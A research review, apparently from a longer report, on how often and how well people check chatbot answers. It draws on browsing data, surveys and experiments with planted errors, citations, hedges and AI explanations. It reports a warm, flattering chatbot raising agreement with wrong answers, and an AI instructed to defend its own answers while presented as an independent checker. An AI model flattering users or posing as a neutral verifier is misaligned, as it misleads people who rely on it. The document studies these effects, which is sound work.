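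The largest set of records for chatbots comes from *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), which used US desktop browsing data from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited an outside website from ChatGPT in 5.4 percent of sessions, while 31.1 percent of Google queries led to such a visit. The ChatGPT figure rose from about 2.6 percent to a peak near 6.7 percent as OpenAI made web search available to more users. Many sessions involved no web search, so they may have contained no links to click.

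Shi and colleagues also found that 74.4 percent of households that used ChatGPT never visited an outside site from it in the ten months. These households averaged only about seven sessions each, so the figure may not reflect a firm habit. If every session had a 5.4 percent chance of leading to a visit, about two thirds of households with seven sessions would have made no visits.

Neither set of records shows whether people were trying to judge an answer. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to study answers from nine AI systems and evaluate their accuracy. The researchers didn't mention the references, but recorded how often the students hovered over or clicked them. Both rates stayed below 25 percent for every system. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with rates of about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. The students often agreed with an answer without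 looking at its references, and rated their satisfaction with most systems above four out of five.

Twelve students are too few to estimate precise rates, and they had little reason to be thorough, since nothing depended on their verdicts. Many of them could probably judge the answer to one question, why leaves change color in the fall, from what they already knew. But the study shows that telling people to evaluate accuracy isn't always enough to make them open the sources.

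### Why the figures differ

Much of the gap comes from what each percentage is a share of.

| Source | Finding | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley and colleagues | 75% check at least sometimes | People who answered a question about checking |
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | 33% always or often click | People who had seen an AI search answer that week |
| Reeves | 26% would click a media link | People who use ChatGPT |
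| Shi and colleagues | 5.4% led to an outside site | ChatGPT sessions |
| Pew Research Center | 1% led to a cited source | Visits to pages with an AI summary |

The surveys report how many people say they click cited links, while the browsing records show how often people click them. By rough arithmetic, people in Pew's data who saw any AI summaries saw them on about 24 different searches during the month. If each of them had a 1 percent chance of clicking a cited link each time, about a fifth would have clicked at least once and could truthfully say that they sometimes click.

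Click-through figures also depend on who is counted. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 4 percent of people in 27 markets always or often click through from chatbots to news sources. Most of the other 96 percent don't use chatbots for news. Among all people who do, 42 percent always or often click through, according to Press Gazette. The Decoder's list of key points puts the 4 percent beside the 44 percent of chatbot users who trust AI news, as if both figures described the same group, though the article mentions the difference in user numbers further down.

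People also check AI answers in ways that clicks on cited links don't capture. Many respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey said they ran a Google search, which Pew would count as continuing to search. Programmers can run the code, and office workers can ask a colleague. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 114 people described comparing AI output with outside sources or their own expertise, but only 23 described examining the references the AI gave.

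A made-up example shows how, given these two explanations, the 75 percent and the 1 percent could both be accurate. Suppose that 75 percent of people check answers, that each of them checks one answer in ten, and that one check in six starts with a cited link, which is close to the ratio in Lee and colleagues' survey. People would then click a cited link after about 1.25 percent of answers, not far from Pew's figure.

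The 33 percent who told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click are harder to reconcile with Pew's data. If they saw as many AI answers as everyone else and clicked on only a quarter of them, the overall rate would be about 8 percent even if nobody else ever clicked. That is about eight times the rate Pew found. The institute says its results are broadly in line with web-tracking data, which seems too generous. The survey also covered countries besides the US, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Some people probably overstated how often they click.

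Respondents may have overstated how much they check because checking sounds responsible. The institute acknowledges in its 2026 report that people tend to give socially desirable answers and may misremember what they did. The order of questions can add to this. Kelley and colleagues asked about checking just after asking how often AI makes mistakes and what kinds it makes, and Lee and colleagues showed participants examples of critical thinking before asking whether they had done any.

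*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) provides more direct evidence that people misreport how they use AI, because it compared participants' self-reports with chat histories they had donated. Across participants, using AI to help think through a choice ranked second in the self-reports but second to last in the histories. Having AI make the decision ranked third in the self-reports and first in the histories. The study didn't measure checking, but the errors made participants look better, and overstating how often they check would do the same.

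Finally, many answers aren't worth checking. In *When Should I Trust This?*, 38.9 percent of people said that high stakes prompted them to double-check. Someone who ignores the sources for 23 trivial searches and opens a source for one search about a medicine is behaving sensibly, but their click rate would be only about 4 percent. Shi and colleagues found some sign of such selectivity. People visited outside sites in about 13 percent of ChatGPT sessions during academic or programming work, well above the average. But they may have gone there to use a tool or read a paper, not to check ChatGPT's answers.

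Chat logs capture some checking that browsing records miss. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used AI models to classify 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude produced something like a document or an app, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. A polished result may have made them less critical, but they may also have tested the app or shown the document to a colleague, which the logs wouldn't show.

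### Checking only what looks wrong

In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 11 percent of the replies mentioned checking when a result looked suspicious, seemed absurd or contradicted what the person already knew. Checking in response to suspicion saves effort and works for errors that are easy to notice. The researchers warn that it may lead people to skip checking when an answer contains only errors that are hard to detect.

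If a chatbot gives a hundred wrong answers and twenty of them look odd, someone who checks only the odd-looking answers will catch at most twenty errors. Checking more carefully won't help, because they never look at the other eighty.

Such errors are common because a language model's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. Readers also need some knowledge of a subject to notice that an answer is odd, and people often ask a chatbot because they lack that knowledge. The patient on simvastatin would question a recommended dose of four kilograms, but would probably notice nothing wrong with 80 milligrams when the linked page listed 20. The wrong cargo measurements in the experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues were of this kind.

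People who check only suspicious answers also get a misleading impression of how reliable the system is. One person told Kelley and colleagues that they hardly ever checked because AI was "usually pretty accurate." People discover some errors without checking, such as when a program crashes or a shop turns out to be closed. But a wrong date in a history answer may never cause trouble, so the user will remember the answer as a good one, and each undetected error makes checking seem less necessary.

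Reeves reports, consistent with this account, that about a quarter of people who used Google's AI Mode once a month finished their search without leaving it, compared with almost 40 percent of daily users. Familiarity may have made the daily users less careful, as Reeves suggests, but people satisfied with the answers from the start would also be more likely to become daily users.

The harm a wrong answer could do is a better trigger for checking, and users can often judge it before reading the answer. A patient, for example, can decide to check anything about doses, however convincing it looks. Users can also benefit from checking a few ordinary-looking answers at random. Checking one in ten would catch at most about a tenth of the errors, but it would give them a fairer idea of how often answers that look fine are wrong.

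## Whether people catch wrong answers when they are free to check

Browsing records show how often people open sources, but not which of the answers they read were wrong. Experimenters can instead plant errors in a chatbot's answers, leave people free to check them, and record what they do. In the experiment closest to everyday searching, people checked far more than browsing records would suggest, but those who opened more web pages were no more likely to get the right answer.

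### Three ways to miss an error

Suppose a chatbot tells the patient on simvastatin that grapefruit is safe. The patient may believe it without checking. The patient may check badly, by searching for "grapefruit safe with statins" and landing on a page about pravastatin, which grapefruit hardly affects. Or the patient may find the health service's warning, understand it, and still believe the chatbot.

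These failures compound. If people check a share a of wrong answers, find good evidence of the error in a share b of those checks, and change their minds in a share u of those cases, the share of errors they catch by checking is

**a · b · u**

With made-up values of 60, 60 and 80 percent, people would catch about 29 percent of errors, and only 48 percent even if they checked every answer. The 48 percent is b · u, which is d in the rule for when a check is worth doing. The formula leaves out errors that people reject without checking because they already know the answer is wrong.

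Few experiments measure whether people check AI advice separately from whether they rely on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of people using AI advice. All 18 examined whether people relied on the advice, but only six examined whether they verified it. A study that records only final answers cannot distinguish someone who never checked from someone who read the right page and ignored it.

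### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. The chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, gave each person about three right answers and three wrong ones. A button opened Google's results for the question, without an AI summary, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

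The experiment randomized the order of the questions, which questions came with wrong answers, and whether a participant's chatbot had a neutral tone or a warm one, with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" It can show what these three things caused, but its other results are correlations.

The questions were deliberately hard. One was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India in the late 19th century, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the Anopheles mosquito. Another was which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela.

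Most participants either always looked things up or never did. Not counting chatbots and AI summaries, 82 people opened web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for only some. People were no more likely to open a page, consult another AI source, or ask the chatbot a follow-up question when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

This makes sense if the wrong answers looked as good as the right ones, but it means people didn't direct their effort to the errors. In written comments, 115 participants described themselves as more selective than this, saying they checked under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. Perhaps some of them found all six questions equally doubtful, or equally safe.

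People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to open ordinary web pages, while those who trusted them more tended to ask the same chatbot more questions. People also opened ordinary pages more often for questions they considered hard for a chatbot. The researchers asked about trust and difficulty afterwards, so it is unclear which caused which. Someone who had just found a page contradicting the chatbot might well decide that the question was too hard for it.

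Doubting the chatbot did not help participants much in telling right answers from wrong ones. When they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, they did better if its answer was wrong but worse if its answer was right. Their doubt reduced overreliance but increased underreliance.

### Why opening pages didn't help

The number of ordinary web pages people opened didn't predict whether they chose the right answer, even when the chatbot was wrong. The choice of questions probably explains part of this. Yazan and colleagues wrote most of the questions to exploit conflicts between sources, and they used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, Wikipedia's article on megadiverse countries put Venezuela ahead of Colombia, so a participant could check the plant question against a well-known source and still get it wrong. Looking up a shop's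 opening hours is less likely to turn up misleading answers. People may also have opened more pages when they were stuck, which would hide some of the benefit of checking.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found more benefit in an earlier experiment with medical questions. People with an AI tool could also consult other sources, and Yazan and colleagues report that web search reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy. People with the AI were still less accurate overall than people without it. Participants themselves reported whether they had used other sources, so the study's evidence about checking is less precise.

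Participants in the newer experiment who generally made more use of other AI sources, such as a second chatbot or an AI summary, got more answers right. But participants were no more accurate on the questions where they used these sources more than usual, which suggests that something else about the people who used them more explains the difference. When the chatbot was wrong, which is when a check matters most, the relationship between using other AI sources and accuracy was too weak to distinguish from chance.

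Participants reached only 1 percent of the ordinary pages they opened through links in the chatbot's answers. Those who checked an answer mostly started over with a search. Although the search button made that easy, the result fits Lee and colleagues' survey, in which few people described examining the references an AI gave.

### Agreeing with a friendly chatbot

The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer. It would raise a 40 percent chance of agreeing to about 58 percent. Only seven people mentioned the tone when explaining how they had decided what to trust, and four of them treated it as a reason to trust the chatbot less.

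Yazan and colleagues emphasize the effect of warmth when the chatbot was wrong, but the estimated effect when it was right was almost as large and only just missed statistical significance. The simplest reading is that warmth made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Warmth had no clear effect on how many answers people got right, partly because someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick one of two other wrong options.

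The tone also had no detectable effect on whether people checked. So even if a company got its users to check more often, a friendly tone might still influence what they concluded.

### What a link does to trust

Links can affect whether people believe an answer even if nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, and some saw citations taken from other people's questions. The system found even the relevant citations after it had produced the answer, by searching Google for pages that matched it.

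Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. Irrelevant citations lowered trust by about 0.27 points compared with relevant ones, which left it only roughly 0.13 points higher than with no citations. The evidence is weak for the claim in the paper's abstract that even random citations raised trust. The one direct comparison covers only answers whose random citations participants had inspected, and participants trusted those answers no more than answers without citations.

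Li and Aral (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Human Trust in AI Search* that bad links can raise trust as much as good ones. They showed 4,927 US adults search responses on nine topics, including gun control and vaccine schedules, using text from Google's AI Overviews. References raised trust as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. The results may differ from those of Ding and colleagues because of how the bad links looked. People in Ding and colleagues' experiment could hover over a citation to see its web address, and an address taken from someone else's question probably looked out of place, while an invented address can look as convincing as a real one.

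Li and Aral found that people who saw AI text with references clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw the same text without references. More clicks are unsurprising when there are more links, but the extra time suggests that some people looked more closely instead of becoming complacent.

Neither experiment shows that links cause people to miss errors. Li and Aral measured whether people trusted the response, not whether they noticed a false statement, and an answer with a broken link can still be true. Ding and colleagues planted no errors, so participants may have been right to trust most of what they read.

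People don't always trust AI more than search. Li and Aral also showed some participants the same information presented as ordinary search results, and on average people trusted it less when they believed AI had produced it. That difference failed one of the statistical checks, but people were also less willing to share the AI version, and that result held up.

Users' confidence in an answer helps determine whether they check it. Experiments in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), as described by Blanchard and colleagues, found a consistent gap between the accuracy of models' answers and users' confidence in them. The gap narrowed when the wording of an answer reflected the model's confidence.

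In the earlier office example, checking was worthwhile whenever the chance of an error was above about 3.6 percent. If the chance is really 10 percent but the worker believes it is 2 percent, the worker applies that rule correctly and still skips every check. This gap costs the office an average of 90 cents per answer compared with checking.

### Searches that make a false claim more believable

People can also check and come away more convinced of something false. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people in the US judged whether news articles were true. Professional fact-checkers' verdicts on the same articles served as the right answers. In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged randomly chosen participants to search online before deciding. This raised the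 chance of rating a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30 percent. The increase was 6.6 to 10.7 points in the other four experiments, one of which took place months after the articles came out, when better information might have been available.

In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly rated it false or misleading, 17.6 percent changed their verdict to true, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly rated it true changed to false or misleading.

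The harm seems to depend on what the search turns up. In the fifth experiment, the researchers recorded people's Google results. People who saw unreliable news sites in at least 10 percent of their results were more likely to believe the false articles than people who hadn't searched, while those who saw only highly reliable sites were not. Aslett and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, since people's results depend partly on what they type.

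The words people searched for made a large difference to the results. Among searches that used a false article's headline or web address, 57 percent returned at least one unreliable site, not counting the article itself, compared with 18 percent of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63 percent returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. Publishers who repeat a false story tend to use the same words, so searching with those words finds them.

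Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 15 points in the fifth experiment, but the increase was smaller or absent when people had already judged the article. Since most news is true, advice to search may still do more good than harm.

None of these people were checking a chatbot, so the lesson applies only in part. Other websites often repeat a false news story, but they are unlikely to repeat a measurement that a chatbot has just made up, so a search should expose that kind of error more easily. A search is more likely to mislead when the chatbot got its mistake from the web, as with Venezuela's plants. The same is true when the user copies the answer's wording into the search box, as the patient does with "grapefruit safe with statins," because the query then contains the chatbot's conclusion.

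### Checking skill or prior knowledge

Some people catch more errors than others, but it is hard to tell whether they check better or just know more. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a 13-item questionnaire with statements such as "I try to check whether AI content is reliable." They then asked 191 paid adults to judge 12 statements from a chatbot. Six were false, including a claim that George Mallory reached the top of Everest in 1922. Half of the statements linked to a relevant page. The rest had a link to an irrelevant page, a broken link or no link.

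People who scored one point higher on the questionnaire were, on average, about 7 percentage points more accurate, although the scores explained only 6 percent of the variation in accuracy between people. The difference was about 10 percentage points on statements without a useful link and 3.5 on statements with one, though the smaller difference could be due to chance.

High scorers may have looked for evidence elsewhere when the chatbot didn't supply it, as Lau and colleagues conclude, or they may have known more to begin with. The instructions told participants that they didn't need other AI tools or search engines, and the researchers had only people's own reports of how they checked. Many adults know that nobody is confirmed to have climbed Everest before 1953, and ten participants listed prior knowledge, such as their own memory, as a method of checking. If high scorers knew more, they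 would also do better when links were useless, and a good link would help everyone else catch up.

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who said they understood terms such as "token" and "hallucination" did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they checked no more often. They may have been more careful in judging the pages they found, or they may have been better informed in general. But participants who reported more familiarity with a question's topic were more likely to accept the wrong answer.

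### Finding the evidence and keeping the answer

The third failure, seeing good evidence and not changing one's mind, is the hardest to measure because researchers need to know what a person believed before checking, what they read, and what they believed afterwards. In their second experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded beliefs before and after people searched, but not the search results they saw. In the fifth, they recorded the results but asked people for their verdict only once. Yazan and colleagues recorded which pages people opened, but not what the pages said or what people thought before seeing them.

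The warm chatbot's effect could be an example of this failure, since it made participants agree with wrong answers more often but didn't make them check less. But if the pages they found contradicted each other, they weren't ignoring clear evidence by agreeing with the chatbot.

Ding and colleagues expected people who inspected an irrelevant citation to trust the chatbot less on later questions, but found no such change. An irrelevant web address is a reason to doubt the citation but only weak evidence that the answer is wrong, so it may have been reasonable for people to trust the chatbot as much as before.

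Blanchard and colleagues describe two studies that come closer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible false information in a chatbot's replies while 77 people used it for quizzes, article summaries and trip planning. The people who relied most on the chatbot sometimes hesitated over the false information and then accepted it. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) found that warning people about AI as a source made them trust AI less in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. In both studies, people had doubts but were still influenced by false information, which is different from reading a clear correction and rejecting it. Of the three shares in the formula, u has the least evidence.

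### From paid participants to ordinary users

People in these experiments probably check more than they would at home. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' study opened at least one outside page for more than 60 percent of the questions. In Shi and colleagues' browsing data, only 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to an outside website. A session isn't the same as a question, and many sessions need no checking, but the difference is large.

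The set-up encouraged checking with a search button on every question page, a small bonus, and an extension that participants knew was recording their browsing. Most people left the survey after the introduction, apparently because they didn't want to install the extension, so those who stayed may have been unusual. Ding and colleagues did less to prompt checking, and their participants hovered over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10 percent. Hovering takes less effort than reading a page, so even that figure is a generous measure of checking.

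For serious questions, the experiments could instead understate how often people check. A wrong answer about a man-eating tigress has almost no consequences for the participant, while a patient asking about a drug has a strong reason to check.

The experiment also made distrust look better than it would be in ordinary use, because errors were planted in half of the chatbot's answers. Someone who rejected every answer in the experiment would avoid one error for each right answer they rejected. With a chatbot that is right 97 percent of the time, the same person would reject about 32 right answers for every error avoided.

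Trick questions make checking look less useful than it usually is, because search results for these questions were misleading and fewer checks succeeded than would on everyday questions. The experiments probably overstate how often people check trivial answers and understate how much a typical check helps. We could therefore learn little about ordinary use from an overall detection rate in such a study. Comparisons within an experiment, such as the finding that people checked wrong answers no more than right ones, are more likely to carry over.

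Experiments that show people a prepared answer also leave out the conversation that would normally produce it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios to work through, some using a chatbot and others using whatever they normally would. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases when tested alone. People using those models identified them in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than people without them. The researchers hadn't planted any errors, but people can leave out an important symptom or fail to take up a correct suggestion, and checking the final answer for false statements won't necessarily reveal either problem.

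### What this means for professionals

Professionals have advantages that most participants lacked. A pharmacist may recognize a wrong dose without opening a source, and knows which reference to consult when in doubt. Professionals also have more to lose if they pass an error on. But they may have to check many answers under a deadline, while the participants had only a handful of questions and nothing else to do.

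The limited evidence gives no reason to assume that expertise solves the problem. Blanchard and colleagues report that Boston Consulting Group consultants in an experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) had trouble recognizing which tasks the AI would do badly, despite their expertise. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) found that the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. But students have less experience than practicing doctors, and a general warning is a weak prompt to check. Blanchard and colleagues classify both studies as measuring reliance but not verification, so neither can show whether participants failed to check or checked and missed the error.

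Professionals also rarely work alone. A colleague, an editor or an opposing lawyer may catch an error the first person missed, while participants in these experiments had nobody to review their answers. But a second reader helps only if they check, and each person may assume the other already has.

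## What happens when checkers are given help, including a second AI

Asking colleagues for help takes up their time, so many tools instead give the person checking an answer an excerpt from the source, a warning that the model is unsure, or another AI's opinion. In experiments, excerpts let people work faster and still catch most errors. AI explanations made people even faster, but those who relied on them usually missed more errors.

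### Three aids for one task

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, asked 162 US adults to check facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, five per article, on points such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One article described a Scottish project that fed predators so they would leave a large grouse's nests alone. The correct answer was that nest predation fell from 53 to 22 percent, and the wrong version was that breeding success rose by 35 percent.

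Each participant had one of three aids: the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, or an AI-written explanation.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy over all answers | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Error detection rate (derived) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
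| Right answers accepted (derived) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

People with explanations accepted 86.5 percent of the answers, whereas a perfect checker would have accepted 70 percent. Judged only on accuracy and speed, the explanation looks like the best choice, because the accuracies don't differ significantly and it is fastest.

The last two rows follow from the reported means. Let D be the error detection rate, the share of wrong answers that people reject, and let A be the share of right answers they accept. Then

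- accuracy = 0.7A + 0.3D
- acceptance = 0.7A + 0.3(1 − D)

Subtracting the second from the first removes A:

**accuracy − acceptance = 0.3(2D − 1)**

For the explanation group, the left side is −0.057, which makes D about 41 percent. Irons and colleagues plot the detection rates without stating them in the text, but their statistical tests also show that people with explanations did far worse on wrong answers than either other group. The derived figures are approximate because the 30 percent share of wrong answers was an average. If the true share was 28 or 32 percent, the figures would move by about two points.

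The explanations saved checkers time but did not help them catch more errors per hour. By a rough calculation from these rates, checkers would catch about 26 errors an hour with the passages and 17 with either of the other aids.

Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if errors were rarer. Suppose 10 percent of answers were wrong and people kept the same habits. People given explanations would judge 92 percent of answers correctly, compared with 89 percent for those given the full article and 84 percent for those given the passages. The explanation would then seem the best aid, even though people using it would accept about 60 wrong answers per thousand, compared with 26 for the full article and 19 for the passages. People given the passages would also reject about 143 right answers per thousand, which does little harm if somebody looks those answers up again but loses correct information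 if they delete them.

Participants had little sense of the difference, and all three groups were about equally confident in their judgments. Those given explanations put more trust in the AI that had extracted the answers, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those given the full article and 4.3 among those given the passages.

The experiment's design put AI explanations at a disadvantage, though. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was right or wrong. In fact, the same small model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS:20B, wrote both the answers and the explanations, and it was instructed to justify the answers. Even so, its explanations sometimes disputed a wrong answer. The 41 percent figure therefore reflects what can happen when people think an AI is checking answers but it has been told to defend them. An AI instructed to find mistakes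 might have helped more.

Unlike a web search, the search for these passages covered only the original article, so a wrong answer could not lead to a page that agreed with it. Aslett and colleagues found that searching the web with a false story's own words tends to turn up sites that repeat it.

Passages have limits as well. On short facts, such as a location, all three groups were about equally accurate. On lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than those with explanations and slightly better than those with passages, though the second difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything in a list, and passage readers seem to have rejected some right answers because they couldn't confirm every part.

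### When the explanation is wrong

An earlier experiment with GPT-3.5 found much the same pattern. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. The claims were based on Wikipedia and worded to fool readers. People with no help were right 59 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for those given ten Wikipedia passages and 74 percent for those given a ChatGPT explanation. People with the explanation took about a minute per claim, while those with the passages took about two and a half.

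The explanations were wrong about 22 percent of the claims. On those claims, people who read the explanations were right 35 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for people given passages and 49 percent for people given no help.

Si and colleagues then had ChatGPT argue both for and against each claim. Showing readers both arguments raised their accuracy from 35 to 56 percent where the single explanation had been wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 percent where that explanation had been right. By rough arithmetic, readers who saw both arguments were right about 69 percent of the time overall, no better than readers who saw one explanation.

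One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT ranked Torre third in a paragraph supporting the claim and fifth in a paragraph opposing it, citing Wikipedia in both. A reader with only these two paragraphs had to choose the more convincing one.

Giving people the passages and an explanation together didn't solve the problem either. When the explanation was wrong, they judged the claim correctly 43 percent of the time, between the figures for the explanation alone and the passages alone. According to the paper's introduction, this combination significantly reduced overreliance, but the paper's test showed no significant difference from the explanation alone. With only 16 people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference.

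When people with both the passages and the explanation did recognize that an explanation was wrong, they mostly relied on the passages. Those with only the explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

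Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. Suppose someone asks an AI whether a maze has a way through, and the answer is yes. The person can believe it or solve the maze, but if the AI draws the path, they can follow it with a finger. The Jacobian counterexample works the same way. But drawing one failed route doesn't prove that a maze has no way through.

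Many AI explanations instead describe what influenced the model, for example by highlighting the words that led it to call a hotel review fake. Even when an explanation correctly shows what influenced the model, the reader may still be unable to tell whether the review is fake.

Fok and Weld collected results on 29 tasks from earlier studies, looking for cases in which a person and an AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five tasks where they judged that the explanation allowed verification. It also happened in three of the other 24, but in those the AI's answer and confidence score were enough without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, and it is easy to fit such judgments to known results. The CSIRO experiment came later and fits their account well, since the passages often contained the words that settled the question.

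### Warnings that the model is unsure

A tool can also signal doubt and leave the checking to the reader. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied this in a medical experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But…*, in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no questions and the AI was wrong on four. Some participants saw plain answers. Others saw some answers that opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", or an impersonal one, such as "It's unclear, but". A final group had no AI and could search the web.

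| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| First-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges helped people catch errors without making them reject more right answers overall. Part of the benefit may have come from extra checking, since people reported searching the web themselves for 34 percent of answers with a first-person hedge and 23 percent of answers without one. People who saw these hedges still caught far fewer of the AI's errors than people who never saw its answers. They were also less inclined to use the system again, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid such wording.

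The wording seems to matter more when people have nothing else to judge an answer by. According to *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4 percent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 percent that began "I am certain it's". In the medical experiment, first-person hedging lowered agreement with the AI only from 81 to 75 percent. Participants in that experiment saw whole paragraphs with links, and not every answer had a hedge.

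Newer tools can mark uncertainty in an AI's answer more precisely, but this doesn't necessarily help. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. One group saw no uncertainty marks. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram scoring each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

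No format improved accuracy, which ranged from 62 to 66 percent. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent. The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it opened links on an estimated 32 percent of questions, down from 56 percent, and searched the web on 25 percent, down from 34. One of them didn't check because "the AI tool [seemed] to summarize all key information". The size of the fall in link clicks is uncertain, because the paper's separate estimates for right and wrong answers are both 20 percent or less, well below its overall estimate of 32.

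The marks came from the model's own estimates, and models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Red marks did help in the car-buying experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, where they mostly coincided with the errors. People need to know how often a tool's warnings match real mistakes before they can judge how far to trust an unmarked answer.

### Sources and contradictions

Links to good pages can help people catch errors. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult questions using prepared AI answers. Each AI answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

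When the AI was wrong and gave only its answer, people caught the error 22 percent of the time. Links raised this to 32 percent, while an explanation lowered it to 17 percent. With both, the rate was 23 percent, so the explanation seems to have cancelled most of the benefit of the links. These rates are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot test had got wrong.

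The links were real and relevant, and the pages tended to be accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Those who clicked still accepted most of the wrong answers. They caught 37 percent of the errors, compared with 24 percent when people had links and didn't click. People chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect who they were. This result is more encouraging than the one from Yazan and colleagues, whose questions exploited conflicts between web pages.

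Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 70 percent of the self-contradictory wrong answers and 83 percent of the consistent ones. The contradictions helped somewhat, but most readers either missed them or accepted the answer anyway. Because only three explanations contradicted themselves, differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

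Zhu and colleagues propose a score, called error verifiability, for how well explanations expose mistakes. Raters judge each answer first without its explanation and then with it. The answers fall into four groups, depending on whether the answer is right and whether the first judgment was correct. The score is the accuracy of the second judgments, averaged across the four groups. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the model is.

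Giving right and wrong answers equal weight changes the CSIRO result in a similar way. Averaging the two derived rates gives 82 percent for both the full article and the passages, and 69 percent for the explanation.

Zhu and colleagues tested ways to make explanations more revealing, using AI models as raters. Rewriting the explanations in simpler, more formal or more structured language had inconsistent effects. Adding hedges where the model was least confident barely helped, because its confidence poorly predicted its mistakes. For mathematics, comparing an answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointing out disagreements raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08, but this didn't work reliably for factual questions. For those, having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. These gains are modest, but they came from adding information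 the original explanation lacked.

### How an automatic claim checker works

Software can do part of this checking automatically. VerifAI, a biomedical search engine by Košprdić and colleagues, is a typical example. It answers questions from the abstracts of research papers, then checks its own answer in four steps:

1. It splits the answer into separate claims.
2. It fetches the abstract that each claim cites.
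3. A second, smaller model compares the claim with the abstract and chooses one of three labels: support, contradict or no evidence.
4. The answer appears with supported text in green and contradictions in red.

Like citation recall and precision, these labels show whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, and they don't mark omissions.

On claims like those in its training data, the checker scored 0.88 out of a maximum of 1 on F1, a measure that counts both missed and mistaken labels. On a different set of claims, about COVID-19, it scored 0.44 and chose the right label only half the time. More training data raised both figures by four percentage points. The checker had the most trouble recognizing contradictions, which were rare in its training data.

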